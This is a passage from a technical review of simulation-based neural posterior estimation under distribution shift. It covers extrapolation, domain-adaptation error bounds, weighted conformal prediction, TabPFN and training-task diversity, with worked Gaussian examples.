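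Suppose the clipped network receives a measurement of 6 and returns a posterior mean of 2, while the nominal posterior mean is 3. If the simulator is right but the parameters now follow N(3, 1), the correct posterior mean is 4.5, and the network error of 1 and the model error of 1.5 add up to 2.5. If the prior is right but the real noise has variance 9, the correct posterior mean is 0.6. The model error is then 2.4, but the clipped network is off by only 1.4, so it is more accurate here than a network that returns the nominal posterior mean exactly.

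The second result is luck, since the network stopped growing for reasons unrelated to the noise. It still shows that accuracy on real parameters is poor evidence about the network error, so tests on data with known answers should report that error separately. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) does something close to this with a Gaussian model in which each observation may be replaced by an outlier. It measures the distance from the network's output to a reference posterior, and separately the distance from the posterior mean to the true parameter.

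In practice the two errors often occur together. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (Rosso and Mayo, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a coastal flood simulator calibrated on historical storms. When a rare Category 5 hurricane arrives, the network may return, with high confidence, parameters that underestimate the peak surge, and only separate checks would reveal the error. The cause could be the network, which was trained on few extreme storms, or the simulator, which may misrepresent extreme winds. Simulating more extreme storms would help in the first case, but in the second it would train the network more thoroughly on the wrong physics. Rosso and Mayo conclude that no method they reviewed fully deals with a structurally wrong simulator.

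The statisticians' argument about identical losses concerns only the network error. It applies even when the simulator is perfect, as in the example with the new prior.

### Architecture and smoothness

The argument about identical losses allows for every way of continuing a function beyond the simulated data. The obvious objection is that a network's architecture and training make some continuations far more likely than others.

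The best-understood case is a network built from ReLU units, which return zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, so it eventually becomes linear along any direction away from the origin. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. Its theorem covers two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, and *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) gives a version for fully connected networks of any depth. A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate well if the target function is close to linear along those directions. As *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the result, these networks learn linear functions when the training data is sufficiently diverse, because the architecture matches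 the mechanism.

The Gaussian example is unusually favourable to a network because the exact posterior mean, x/2, and the constant variance are both linear in x. A real ReLU network trained on measurements between −4 and 4 would probably continue with a slope near ½ and do much better at x = 10 than the clipped network. The clipped network shows that a network with a small loss can still do badly there, but it is not a forecast of what training would produce.

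But the architecture doesn't rule it out. Two ReLU units are enough to build its posterior mean:

½ ReLU(x + 4) − ½ ReLU(x − 4) − 2.

Beyond ±4 this is a straight line, as the theorem requires, but its slope is 0 when it should be ½. Knowing that a network continues in a straight line narrows the possibilities but doesn't guarantee the right slope. Small errors in the slope can also greatly distort the reported uncertainty. Suppose a network outputs the logarithm of the variance, a common way to keep the variance positive, and beyond x = 4 this output falls by 0.1 per unit when it should be constant. By x = 20 the reported variance is a fifth of the correct one.

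Most posteriors are also harder to extrapolate than this one. In the ball-throwing example without wind, a low and a high angle both explain a given distance. As the distance grows, the two angles approach each other faster and faster until they meet at 45 degrees for the longest possible throw. Straight lines fitted to shorter throws would miss the meeting point, and no angle explains a distance longer than the maximum.

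The theorems also do not carry over automatically to other architectures. *Exactness at Inference* reports a test with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU that grows linearly on one side and goes to zero on the other. The measured network diverged on both sides, although the shape of a single unit would suggest that it diverges on one side and flattens out on the other. A researcher who wants to rely on the architecture therefore needs a theorem for the particular network or a test of it, and must also know something about the shape of the posterior outside the training range.

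Rödder and colleagues use smoothness and architecture in their 2025 theory of neural estimators, but not to extrapolate. They assume that the posterior mean is a continuous function of the data. A classical theorem then guarantees that some network approximates it as closely as desired, but only inside a bounded box of possible datasets. To handle data outside the box, they also assume that the parameters lie in a bounded range and that the simulator rarely produces such data, whatever the parameter. They then limit the network's output to a bounded interval that contains every possible parameter, so its error outside the box can be large but is bounded. Because data rarely fall outside the box, this error adds little to the average error.

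This is the clipped network again. If every possible parameter lies between −2 and 2, the exact posterior mean does too, so clipping the output at ±2 does no harm. Clipping does harm in the Gaussian example because the parameters there are unbounded. The proof also requires data outside the box to be rare, and they may be common after a shift.

Rödder and colleagues say they rely on a bounded range because networks "excel at interpolating data but struggle with extrapolation". They conclude that the training parameters must cover the whole range of interest, which is a problem when the application provides no natural bounds. Even inside the range, their guarantee holds only on average over the prior. They say it is an open question whether the estimator converges for one fixed true parameter.

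## The view that guarantees carry over when the shift can be bounded

The argument about identical losses depends on data that the simulator almost never produces. If such data are also rare in deployment, errors on them can add little to the average error, and a guarantee for the training distribution extends to the new one in a weaker form. Researchers in domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one distribution and used on another, have proved many bounds of this kind. Each bound limits the average error in deployment in terms of the average error in training and some measure of distance between the two distributions.

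### Bounds from the density ratio

Let e(x) be the network error at x, meaning the KL divergence from the nominal posterior to the network's output. Let p(x) be the density of the training data and p\*(x) the density of the deployment data. The density ratio w(x) = p\*(x)/p(x) is how many times likelier a dataset is in deployment than in training. Writing E for an average over training data and E\* for an average over deployment data,

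E\*[e] = ∫ p\*(x) e(x) dx = ∫ w(x) p(x) e(x) dx ≤ (max w) · E[e].

This one line is the whole proof. It works because e is never negative, and it requires w to have a finite maximum.

Suppose that in the Gaussian example the deployment parameters follow N(m, 0.25), so the data follow N(m, 1.25). The largest density ratio is then √1.6 · exp(2m²/3), which is about 2.5 at m = 1 and 510 at m = 3. If the network's average error in training is 0.001 nats, its average error in deployment is at most 0.0025 nats at m = 1 and 0.51 nats at m = 3. With an error of 0.51 nats, the posterior mean could be off by a full standard deviation.

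A network could in principle reach the limit of 0.51, but only a very odd one. At m = 3, the ratio peaks at x = 8. To come close, a network would need an error of about 130,000 nats on every measurement above 8 and no error anywhere else.

Under prior shift, a researcher can bound w without evaluating the likelihood. The density ratio at x is the average of the prior ratio r(θ) = p\*(θ)/p(θ) over the nominal posterior for x, so it cannot exceed the largest prior ratio. In the example, the largest prior ratio is 3.9 at m = 1 and 807 at m = 3, regardless of how many measurements each dataset contains.

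The bound fails when the ratio has no maximum, which happens easily. For the shift to N(3, 1) in the first section, the ratio is exp(1.5x − 2.25), which grows without limit as x increases. The ratio is also unbounded when the real noise has variance 9 and the simulator uses 1.

A second version replaces the largest ratio with a typical one. Because w averages 1 over the training data, the deployment error can also be written as

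E\*[e] = E[e] + Cov(w, e),

where the covariance is taken over the training data. Error rises in deployment if the network is worse on the datasets that become more common, and falls if it is better on them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so

E\*[e] ≤ E[e] + √(χ² · Var(e)).

Here χ² is the chi-square divergence, which is the variance of w over the training data. It can be finite even when w has no maximum.

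The clipped network from the previous section, which stops adjusting its posterior beyond ±4, has an average training error of about 0.0004 nats. Its deployment errors can be computed exactly and compared with both bounds.

| Deployment parameters | Largest density ratio | Actual error (nats) | Density-ratio bound | Chi-square bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 0.25) | 2.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.0095 |
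| N(3, 0.25) | 510 | 0.030 | 0.20 | 0.064 |
| N(3, 1) | no maximum | 0.070 | none | 0.12 |

At m = 1 the clipped network does better than in training, because the new data are less spread out and seldom go beyond ±4. For the shift to N(3, 1), only the chi-square bound applies, and it is less than twice the actual error.

The chi-square bound requires the variance of the error over the training data, which can be large even when the average error is small. The bound also becomes infinite if the deployment parameters have a variance of 3 or more, or if the noise has a variance of 9.

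With a real simulator, neither bound gives a number for the KL error, because the training loss includes an unknown constant, which leaves E[e] unknown. The density-ratio bound also applies to losses that a researcher can measure on fresh simulations, such as how often a 90% region misses the true parameter. For pairs (θ, x), the simulator's likelihood cancels from the ratio and leaves r(θ). A region that misses 10% of the time under the training distribution therefore misses at most 39% of the time at m = 1.

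### Total variation and discrepancy

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It lies between 0 and 1, so it is finite for every shift. If a loss ℓ lies between 0 and B, then

E\*[ℓ] − E[ℓ] = ∫ ℓ(x)(p\*(x) − p(x)) dx ≤ B · TV.

We can prove the inequality by dropping the region where p\* is smaller than p, which contributes nothing positive, and replacing ℓ by B in the rest. This leaves B times the extra probability that deployment gives to the region where p\* is larger, and that extra probability is the total variation distance.

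The KL error has no maximum, but the loss for missing the true parameter is either 0 or 1. At m = 1, the distance between the two priors is 0.55, so a nominal 90% region has at least 35% coverage. This bound is weaker than the 61% from the density ratio, and both are far below the 88% coverage of a perfect inference network. At m = 3, the distance is 0.96 and the bound allows any coverage, while the actual coverage is 27%.

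TV counts every difference between the distributions, including those that do not affect the network. In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues published a bound for classifiers that counts only differences a given class of classifiers can detect. An inference network acts as a classifier when it chooses between two models or decides whether a parameter is positive. Let R(h) and R\*(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in training and deployment. The discrepancy D is the largest change, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, in how often the two disagree. Then

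R\*(h) ≤ R(h) + D + J,

where the joint error J is the smallest value of R(g) + R\*(g) that any single classifier g in the class can achieve.

For the proof, let g be the classifier that achieves J. Whenever h is wrong in deployment, either g is wrong or h and g disagree, so R\*(h) is at most R\*(g) plus their rate of disagreement in deployment. That rate is at most D higher than in training. In training, h and g can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most R(h) + R(g). Adding these up gives the bound.

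The joint error makes the result a poor fit for inference from noisy data. Suppose the task in the Gaussian example is to decide whether θ is positive. The best rule, checking whether x is positive, is wrong 25% of the time. With no shift, D is 0 and J is 50%, so the bound allows an error rate of 75%, which is worse than guessing. When there is a shift, estimating J requires the true answers for some deployment data. Without them, one has to assume that J is small, which amounts to assuming that one rule works well on both distributions.

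### Bounds from smoothness

If training and deployment data never overlap, the density ratio gives no useful bound and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. For a class as flexible as neural networks, the discrepancy is usually at its maximum too. A bound based on smoothness can still be informative because it accounts for how far the data have moved.

The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the error changes by at most L for each unit of change in x, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Then

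E\*[e] ≤ E[e] + L · W.

We can prove this by pairing each training dataset x with a deployment dataset x′ so that the average distance between paired datasets is as small as possible. For each pair, e(x′) is at most e(x) plus L times the distance between x and x′, and averaging over the pairs gives the bound.

The KL error in the Gaussian example grows with the square of the mistake in the posterior mean, so it is not Lipschitz, but the mistake itself can be. For the clipped network, the mistake is Lipschitz with constant L = ½. A shift to N(3, 1) moves the data by W = 3, so the average mistake is at most about 1.5, and the actual average is 0.10.

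*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives a Wasserstein bound on how far a network's predictions can be from the Bayesian ones when the inputs follow a new distribution. The bound applies to networks that, like prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), learn a prediction task from examples in their input. It requires that the distribution of tasks and the noise stay the same, and that the data lie in a bounded region, at least with high probability. These assumptions exclude prior shift, but the network still has a well-defined target because each task specifies labels even for inputs that training never included. In parameter inference, however, the nominal posterior is undefined for any dataset the simulator cannot produce, so there is no error to bound.

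Smoothness also leads to a guarantee for a single dataset, which a bound on average error alone cannot provide. *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* (2023) proves one for amortized posteriors. The argument is simplest when x is one number. If the network has a large error at some x₀ and the error changes slowly with x, it must also be large nearby. Where training data are common, such errors would raise the average training error, so a small average rules them out. The bound depends on the average error, on how fast the network and the true posterior can change, and on the evidence p(x₀), which is the training density at the observed data.

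In the Gaussian example, if the average mistake in the posterior mean is 0.001 and L = ½, the mistake can be at most 0.04 at x = 0, but up to 1.15 at x = 6 and 3.15 at x = 10. The clipped network, whose average mistake is also about 0.001, is off by 1 at x = 6 and by 3 at x = 10. It was built to show how badly a network with a small loss can do, and its mistakes at these points are close to the largest that this degree of smoothness permits. *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* draws the same conclusion in general, that one cannot expect a good estimate for a particular dataset when its evidence is close to zero.

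The guarantee also weakens quickly as datasets grow. In one dimension, the largest possible error at a given point is proportional to the square root of the average error. For a dataset of n numbers, by the same argument, it is proportional to the average error raised to the power 1/(n + 1), because a narrow peak of error takes up very little volume in many dimensions and so adds little to the average. If the average error is 0.001, this factor is about 0.03 for n = 1 and 0.5 for n = 9.

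### The correct posterior moves too

The bounds on e(x) limit only the network error. At m = 3 and x = 3, the nominal posterior is N(1.5, 0.5), while the correct posterior under the new prior is N(3, 0.2). The divergence between them, which is the model error, is about 2.4 nats, nearly five times the 0.51 nats that the density-ratio bound allowed for the network. At m = 1, the guarantee limits the network error to 0.0025 nats, but the model error averages 0.52 nats.

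Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, prove the general version for PFNs. Under a new distribution of tasks, the best possible predictor is the Bayesian one for that distribution, and the network was trained towards a different one. They split a PFN's deployment error, measured against an oracle that knows the true task, into five terms:

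- coverage error, the distance from the deployment tasks to the nearest tasks the training prior can generate;
- amortization error, the network's average distance from the exact Bayesian prediction under the training prior;
- context error, which even an exact Bayesian makes because the dataset is finite;
- a transport term, which is the covariance between the density ratio of the tasks and the network's error on them;
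- an off-support term for tasks and dataset sizes that the training prior cannot generate.

Pretraining controls only the amortization error. The transport term can be negative because tasks the network handles well may be more common in deployment than in pretraining, and the off-support term can be negative because some networks generalize beyond their prior.

For prior shift, the average model error has an exact formula. The KL divergence between the joint distributions of θ and x can be split in two ways, by starting from the parameters or from the data. Since the simulator is the same in both distributions, equating the two gives

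average model error = KL(new prior‖old prior) − KL(new data‖old data).

At m = 3 this is 4.82 − 2.30 = 2.52 nats. The model error is therefore the part of the prior shift that does not appear in the distribution of the data. A researcher who compares deployment data with simulations can detect only the part that does appear there.

With 100 measurements of the same θ in each dataset, the average model error at m = 3 falls from 2.52 to about 0.06 nats, because the data outweigh either prior. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) proves a related result for a predictor that is exactly Bayesian under its training prior. With T observations from a true task θ₀, the average error of the predictor's posterior over tasks is at most a constant times log(1/π(θ₀))/T, plus a term of order log(T)/T that depends little on the prior. Here π(θ₀) is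 the training density at the true task. In the Gaussian example, log(1/π) is 0.9 at θ₀ = 0 and 5.4 at θ₀ = 3, so a parameter in the tail takes more data to identify, but not prohibitively more. If the training prior excludes the true task, the error may not vanish. A heavier-tailed prior reduces the data needed to identify an unusual task, which is one argument for training on a wider distribution.

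Their theorem applies to the ideal predictor, and a real network must still be accurate on such data. As the number of measurements rises from 1 to 100, the largest density ratio at m = 3 rises from 510 to 795, so the guarantee for the network gets slightly worse while the model error nearly disappears.

*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes a bound on how far the posterior for a single dataset can move in total variation. If the assumed prior is within ε of the true one, the two posteriors are within 2κε of each other, where κ depends on the likelihood and the true prior. A direct proof gives κ as the likelihood's largest value divided by the evidence under the true prior. In the Gaussian example κ is at least 1.1, so at m = 1 the bound is at least 1.2, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. The bound is useful only for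 much smaller errors in the prior.

### Weighted conformal prediction

The conformal method of Patel and colleagues guarantees coverage of the true parameter only for data from the training distribution. Within that distribution, the guarantee accounts for network error and model error together. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the conformal guarantee to shifted data by weighting the calibration scores. This weighting can be applied to an inference network under prior shift.

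1. Simulate calibration pairs from the training prior and compute their scores as in the unweighted method.
2. Give each pair a weight equal to the prior ratio r at its parameter.
3. For a new dataset and a candidate parameter θ, add one more score, set to infinity, with weight r(θ).
4. Divide all the weights by their total and find the threshold at which the scores up to that point hold 90% of the weight.
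5. Include θ in the region if its own score is no higher than the threshold.

This works because, if the calibration pairs and the new pair are pooled without regard to order, each pair is equally likely to be the new one when there is no shift, and has a probability proportional to its density ratio when there is. The weighted scores therefore have the right distribution for the new score, and coverage is at least 90% however inaccurate the network is. As with the unweighted method, this coverage is an average over datasets.

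Tibshirani and colleagues mainly study covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation of the output to the input stays the same. For an inference network, that would mean new data with unchanged posteriors, whereas prior shift changes the posteriors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers label shift, in which the distribution of the quantity to be predicted changes. In prior shift that quantity is θ, so the weights above depend on θ and not on x.

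Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA aerofoils. They resampled part of the test data to create a known shift and averaged the coverage of nominal 90% intervals over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. Coverage was 91.0% when they instead estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell the original inputs from the shifted ones and used its odds as weights. The ratio was easy to estimate in this case because there were only five input variables and one of the two classifiers they tried could represent the shift exactly.

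Weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration sample, which is commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw². In the aerofoil experiment, this estimate accounted for the extra variation in coverage between splits. In the Gaussian example, 999 calibration pairs have an effective sample size of about 373 at m = 1 but only about 4 at m = 3. At m = 3, the candidate θ = 3 has a weight of 180, while the calibration weights typically total 999, so the candidate has about 15% of the combined weight. Because this exceeds 10%, the threshold becomes infinite, and the region includes θ = 3 whatever the data are. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the region is not very useful.

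A researcher who knows the new prior can avoid this problem by simulating calibration pairs from it and using ordinary conformal prediction. Weighting is mainly worthwhile when simulations are slow and must be reused. If the new prior is unknown, r is hard to estimate. A classifier can compare two sets of data, but the parameters are unobserved in deployment, so the researcher has to infer their distribution from the data. The exact guarantee no longer holds when the weights are estimated this way.

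A researcher who knows the new prior exactly can simulate from it and measure the network's coverage directly. The density-ratio bound is more useful when the researcher knows only that no parameter value is more than, say, four times as likely under the new prior as in training, because the bound holds for every such prior. Distributionally robust training goes further and minimizes the worst-case error over such a set of priors.

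### How tight the bounds are in practice

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 papers with bounds for domain adaptation and report that none computed the full value of its bound. Most of the bounds contain a term that requires labelled deployment data, often a version of the joint error. Many of these bounds also involve a maximum over all classifiers in the class, which is intractable for neural networks. An approximate search for the maximum would underestimate it.

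They selected four bounds that looked more practical and tested them on image classification. One task used handwritten digits on plain and on photographic backgrounds, mixed in different proportions for training and deployment. The other used chest X-rays from two collections. In both tasks the relation between image and label stayed the same, the training data covered the deployment data, and the largest density ratio was about 11. Even so, the upper limits that all four bounds gave for the error rate were initially above 100%.

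The main cause was the limited number of training examples. These bounds include a term that grows with how far training moves the network's weights from a starting distribution, which cannot depend on the data used to compute the bound. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced this term by training briefly on part of the data, centring the starting distribution on the result, and computing the bound on the rest. Some of the bounds then fell below 100%. The tightest bound that required no deployment labels multiplied each training example's loss by its density ratio. It assumed the ratios were known exactly, and it applied to a distribution over networks rather than to a single network. None of the bounds was tight enough to show when training should stop.

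Inference networks have an advantage here because a researcher with a fast simulator can test a trained network on as many fresh simulations as needed. The guarantee then needs almost no allowance for limited data, at least for losses that simulations can measure. The density ratio still weakens the guarantee. In the calculation for m = 1, which involves no sampling error, the guaranteed coverage is 61% when the actual coverage is 88%.

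Whether the density ratio is manageable depends on what has shifted. Breitholtz and Johansson cite a 2021 result by D'Amour and colleagues that overlap vanishes in high dimensions even between Gaussians with slightly different means. Datasets often have many dimensions, but under prior shift the density ratio never exceeds the largest prior ratio, however large the dataset is. This limit doesn't apply when the simulator is wrong. Suppose the real noise in the Gaussian example has variance 0.9 and the simulator uses 1. The largest density ratio is 1.03 for a single measurement but 184 for a dataset of 100, because the small discrepancy recurs in every measurement. A bound based on the density ratio is therefore reasonable for a moderate and well-understood change in the prior, but poor for a simulation gap.

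Hülskamp and colleagues say that quantifying the coverage, transport and off-support terms for PFNs on real data remains an open problem, but their experiments give some indication of the transport term's sign. They trained PFNs on a prior for which long MCMC runs could provide a reference answer, and found that the networks came very close to it on average. The remaining differences were concentrated on a small share of inputs. They appeared at small dataset sizes when all sizes were equally common in training, and at large sizes when training favoured small datasets. If errors are generally largest where training examples are rare, a shift towards such data will raise the average error, and the transport term will be positive in the cases that matter most.

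## The view that wider training is the answer

If a network's errors are largest where training examples are rare, an obvious remedy is to train on more examples of that kind. Researchers who take this view widen the prior, the simulator or the range of models until the training distribution covers the data they expect in deployment, so that the ordinary guarantee applies.

Wider training can work where extra simulations from the same simulator do not. In the moving-average experiment of Frazier and colleagues, the simulator fixed the variance of the shocks at 1, so it almost never produced a series with a sample variance of 0.01. A simulator that also drew the shock variance from a broad prior would produce such series regularly.

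Widening the prior helps similarly in the Gaussian example. Suppose a researcher expects the parameters to follow N(m, 1) in deployment but does not know m. For each simulated dataset, the researcher can draw m from N(0, 9) and then θ from N(m, 1), which amounts to drawing θ from N(0, 10). A perfect network trained this way returns N(10x/11, 10/11) instead of N(x/2, 1/2). If the deployment parameters follow N(3, 1), the average model error is 0.30 nats instead of 2.25, and the nominal 90% intervals contain the true parameter 90% of the time instead of 32%. The density ratio was unbounded for this shift but is now at most 3.9, so the density-ratio bound also limits the network error.

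### A prior over tables

The most ambitious use of this idea is TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is a prior-data fitted network (PFN) that classifies the rows of a table. Its users supply tables from any field, so its training distribution has to cover tables in general. Hollmann and colleagues generate the training tables from random structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus some noise. They build each table roughly as follows.

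1. Draw the number of rows, with every size from 1 to 1,023 equally likely.
2. Draw a random causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others, and how.
3. Run the model once for each row, with fresh noise.
4. Use some of the variables as features and another as the label, and hide the labels that the network has to predict.

We might expect this prior to cover real tables because real columns usually come from a causal process too. The label can be an effect of the features or a cause of them, as when a disease causes the symptoms used to diagnose it. The mechanisms can also be arbitrarily complex, so Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, calls the prior essentially nonparametric.

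Nagler proves a theorem that supports the use of broad priors. Under some regularity conditions, the exact Bayesian predictor converges, as the number of rows grows, to whichever distribution allowed by the prior is closest to the truth in KL divergence, even if the prior excludes the truth itself. A broader prior will often contain a closer approximation, so it leaves a smaller error in the limit. But convergence can be very slow if the prior gives most of its probability to the wrong kinds of table, and Nagler leaves open how fast it is for TabPFN's prior.

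### Why more rows help, and where they stop helping

The theorem is about the exact Bayesian predictor, which TabPFN only approximates, and only for tables up to the size it trained on. Yet Hollmann and colleagues found that its predictions kept improving on tables with more than 1,000 rows. Nagler sees no reason to think that the network still behaves like a Bayesian predictor under any prior on such tables. He therefore analyses the trained network as a fixed function of the table and splits its error into variance and bias. The variance is how much the prediction changes between tables drawn from the same source. The bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over all such tables.

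The variance vanishes as the number of rows n grows if no single row has too much influence on the prediction. If replacing one row changes the prediction by at most a constant times 1/n^α, the random part of the error is of order n^(1/2 − α), which goes to zero when α is above 1/2. A transformer's attention layers take a weighted average of the rows, and if the features and the network's weights are bounded, each row's share of the average is at most a constant times 1/n. This gives α = 1, so the variance falls like 1/n. The result holds whatever the network has learned, even if its weights are random.

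Bias is harder to remove. Nagler proves that if a predictor's bias vanishes for a rich enough class of sources, the predictor must be local. This means that in a large table, only the rows with features close to the new input noticeably affect the prediction, so replacing the labels of all the other rows with labels from a different source would hardly change it.

For example, suppose a single feature x is spread evenly and the probability of label 1 is ½ + ½ sin x. A simple predictor averages the labels of all rows within a distance of 1 from the given x. At x = π/2 the true probability is 1, but the average approaches 0.92 as rows are added, because it includes rows where label 1 is less likely. To remove this bias, the distance has to shrink as the table grows.

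An attention layer still gives distant rows some influence as the table grows. It weights each row exponentially by a similarity score between the row and the new input. If the feature follows N(0, 1) and a row with feature s has score wxs, where x is the new input's feature and w is a learned constant, the weighted rows are distributed like N(wx, 1). The weighting moves their centre towards the new input but leaves their spread unchanged, however many rows there are. A transformer with several attention heads can combine their outputs into a better approximation, and training encourages this for the table sizes it includes. For larger tables, Nagler finds no reason to expect the bias to keep falling.

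His theorems cover a transformer with a single layer, so he also tested the real TabPFN on 500 simulated datasets, each with five Gaussian features. The probability of label 1 was a sine wave in the sum of the features. As predicted, the variance fell like 1/n, while the bias fell until the tables reached about 1,000 rows and then levelled off above zero. He then gave the network only the rows nearest to each new input, about 22 out of 1,000 or 60 out of 10,000. The bias then continued to fall beyond 1,000 rows, but the variance was slightly larger.

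Supporters of wider training could include larger tables, but a standard transformer's computation grows with the square of the number of rows. Newer networks such as TabICL (Qu et al., 2025) are built for large tables. Nagler's measurements apply only to the 2022 version of TabPFN, but they show that a broad prior over sources does not guarantee good behaviour at table sizes absent from training.

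### What makes training tasks diverse

PFNs are an example of in-context learning, in which a transformer solves a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In-context learning is amortized inference with the task as the unknown parameter. A training distribution can therefore be wide in several senses, and researchers have studied which of them matter.

In 2023 Raventós and colleagues studied how the number of training tasks affects what a network learns. A network trained on a finite set of tasks can learn either the Bayesian predictor for exactly those tasks or the one for the whole distribution they came from, and only the second does well on new tasks. Azizian and Hasan report that the networks needed thousands of tasks to perform best in linear regression with 16 or 64 examples per task. Later work found that this number varies considerably with the setting.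 The test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so these experiments provide little evidence about performance under a distribution shift.

Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*, prove a theorem about tasks from a different distribution. Each task is an unknown invertible matrix A. The network receives example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = A⁻¹xᵢ, where the inputs xᵢ follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, and it has to predict A⁻¹x for a new x. Their network is a transformer with one linear attention layer, which in this setting reduces to

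prediction = P · (average of yᵢxᵢᵀ) · Q · x.

Training sets only the matrices P and Q. As the number of examples grows, the average approaches A⁻¹Σ, so the prediction approaches PA⁻¹ΣQx. Setting P = I and Q = Σ⁻¹ makes this limit correct for every task, including tasks unlike any in training. But training may find other matrices that work only for the training tasks.

Cole and colleagues define diversity in these terms. A training distribution is diverse relative to a deployment distribution if every choice of P and Q that is optimal for the first, with unlimited examples per task, is also optimal for the second. Their theorem says that the deployment error is then at most a constant times the sum of three terms:

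- the error on the training distribution;
- the distance from the trained weights to the nearest optimal ones;
- a measure of the difference between the two task distributions, divided by the number of examples in the deployment task.

All three go to zero with more data, so the shift in tasks does no lasting harm.

They give two conditions that are each enough for diversity. The first is that the training distribution covers every task that can occur in deployment, which is the usual aim of wider training. The second, which does not require coverage, is that only multiples of the identity commute with every product A₁A₂⁻¹ of training matrices. Under this second condition, the training distribution is diverse relative to any deployment distribution whose matrices and inverses are bounded.

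An example shows what this second condition rules out. Suppose Σ = I and all training tasks are diagonal 2 × 2 matrices. Let P be diagonal with entries 1 and 2, and Q diagonal with entries 1 and ½. For a diagonal A, the factors cancel and PA⁻¹Q = A⁻¹, so the training loss is zero. But if A⁻¹ has b in both off-diagonal positions, the network uses b/2 in one and 2b in the other. Training on diagonal entries from a thousandth to a thousand would not expose this mistake, but adding one task with a non-zero off-diagonal entry would, because P and Q would then have to be multiples of the identity.

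Here again, two networks have the same loss. The fix is to train on a different kind of task, since a wider range of the same kind does not help. The problem does not arise for ordinary linear regression with a single output, where P is a number. An earlier theorem, which Cole and colleagues extend, guarantees good predictions in that case even for tasks far outside the training distribution.

Cole and colleagues trained on 5,000 tasks with 10 × 10 matrices whose eigenvalues lay between 1 and 2, then tested on other ranges. With enough examples, the error was almost the same as on the training distribution. They then trained only on multiples of the identity, which are not diverse. A network that started near P = Q = I generalized to other tasks. One that started near a different optimal pair did worse on them, although both starting points were close to perfect on the training tasks.

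Training on diverse tasks does not protect against a change in the inputs. The network has learned Q = Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the training covariance, which is wrong when the covariance changes. In one dimension, if the inputs have variance 1 in training and 4 in deployment, the prediction approaches four times the right answer as the network receives more examples. Cole and colleagues prove a bound for this case that includes the difference between the two covariances, which does not shrink with more data. In their experiments, the network failed to generalize.

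The theorem depends on the network being simple. Training has only P and Q to choose, so a few kinds of task are enough to determine the solution. A large nonlinear transformer can fit its training tasks in many more ways, and Cole and colleagues leave a suitable definition of diversity for nonlinear problems to future work. The network's simplicity also limits its accuracy. The examples have no noise, so ten independent ones determine a 10 × 10 matrix exactly, but the network's squared error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

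### Priors with heavier tails

A researcher who cannot predict which tasks will arise in deployment can train on a distribution that gives extreme tasks more probability. In Azizian and Hasan's theorem, the amount of data needed to identify a task grows with log(1/π), where π is the task's density under the training distribution. The table compares log(1/π) under a standard Gaussian prior and a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance.

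| True task θ | log(1/π), Gaussian prior | log(1/π), Student-t prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

For a task at 10, the Student-t prior needs about a fifth as much data as the Gaussian. For moderately unusual tasks, such as those at 1 or 2, it needs somewhat more. The heavier tail changes the ideal predictor and also gives a real network examples of extreme tasks to learn from. About 2 in 1,000 tasks from the Student-t prior lie beyond ±6, compared with 2 in a billion from the Gaussian.

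Azizian and Hasan tested the idea by training transformers on linear regression with eight coefficients and up to 64 noisy examples per task. They drew the coefficients from a Gaussian or from Student-t distributions with 3, 5 or 10 degrees of freedom, all with variance 1. They drew the test tasks from a Gaussian that they shifted progressively further from the centre. With a fresh set of training tasks at every step, the Gaussian prior gave the lowest error for small shifts, and the heavy-tailed Student-t priors did better for large ones.

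The advantage of heavy-tailed priors on distant tasks depended on having many training tasks. It disappeared when Azizian and Hasan trained on a small fixed set. This agrees with another of their theorems, which bounds the gap between the error on the training set and the error on new tasks from the same prior. The bound grows as the tail gets heavier, because a few extreme tasks can dominate the average, and shrinks as the number of tasks increases. Heavy tails are therefore a small problem for a researcher with a fast simulator and a potentially serious one for a researcher with a slow simulator.

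The trade-off was weaker in a second problem, predicting the next value of a random process that keeps returning to an unknown mean. There the heavy-tailed priors stayed competitive on ordinary tasks and did better on distant ones. In linear regression, changing the tail within a family whose tails all decay exponentially had little effect.

Making a Gaussian prior wider increased the error on ordinary tasks and left the error on shifted ones unchanged. The theorem suggests that an ideal predictor would improve on shifted tasks, since a wider Gaussian has a higher density at distant tasks. The trained transformers evidently differed from the ideal predictor in some way that affected this result.

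### One network for many models

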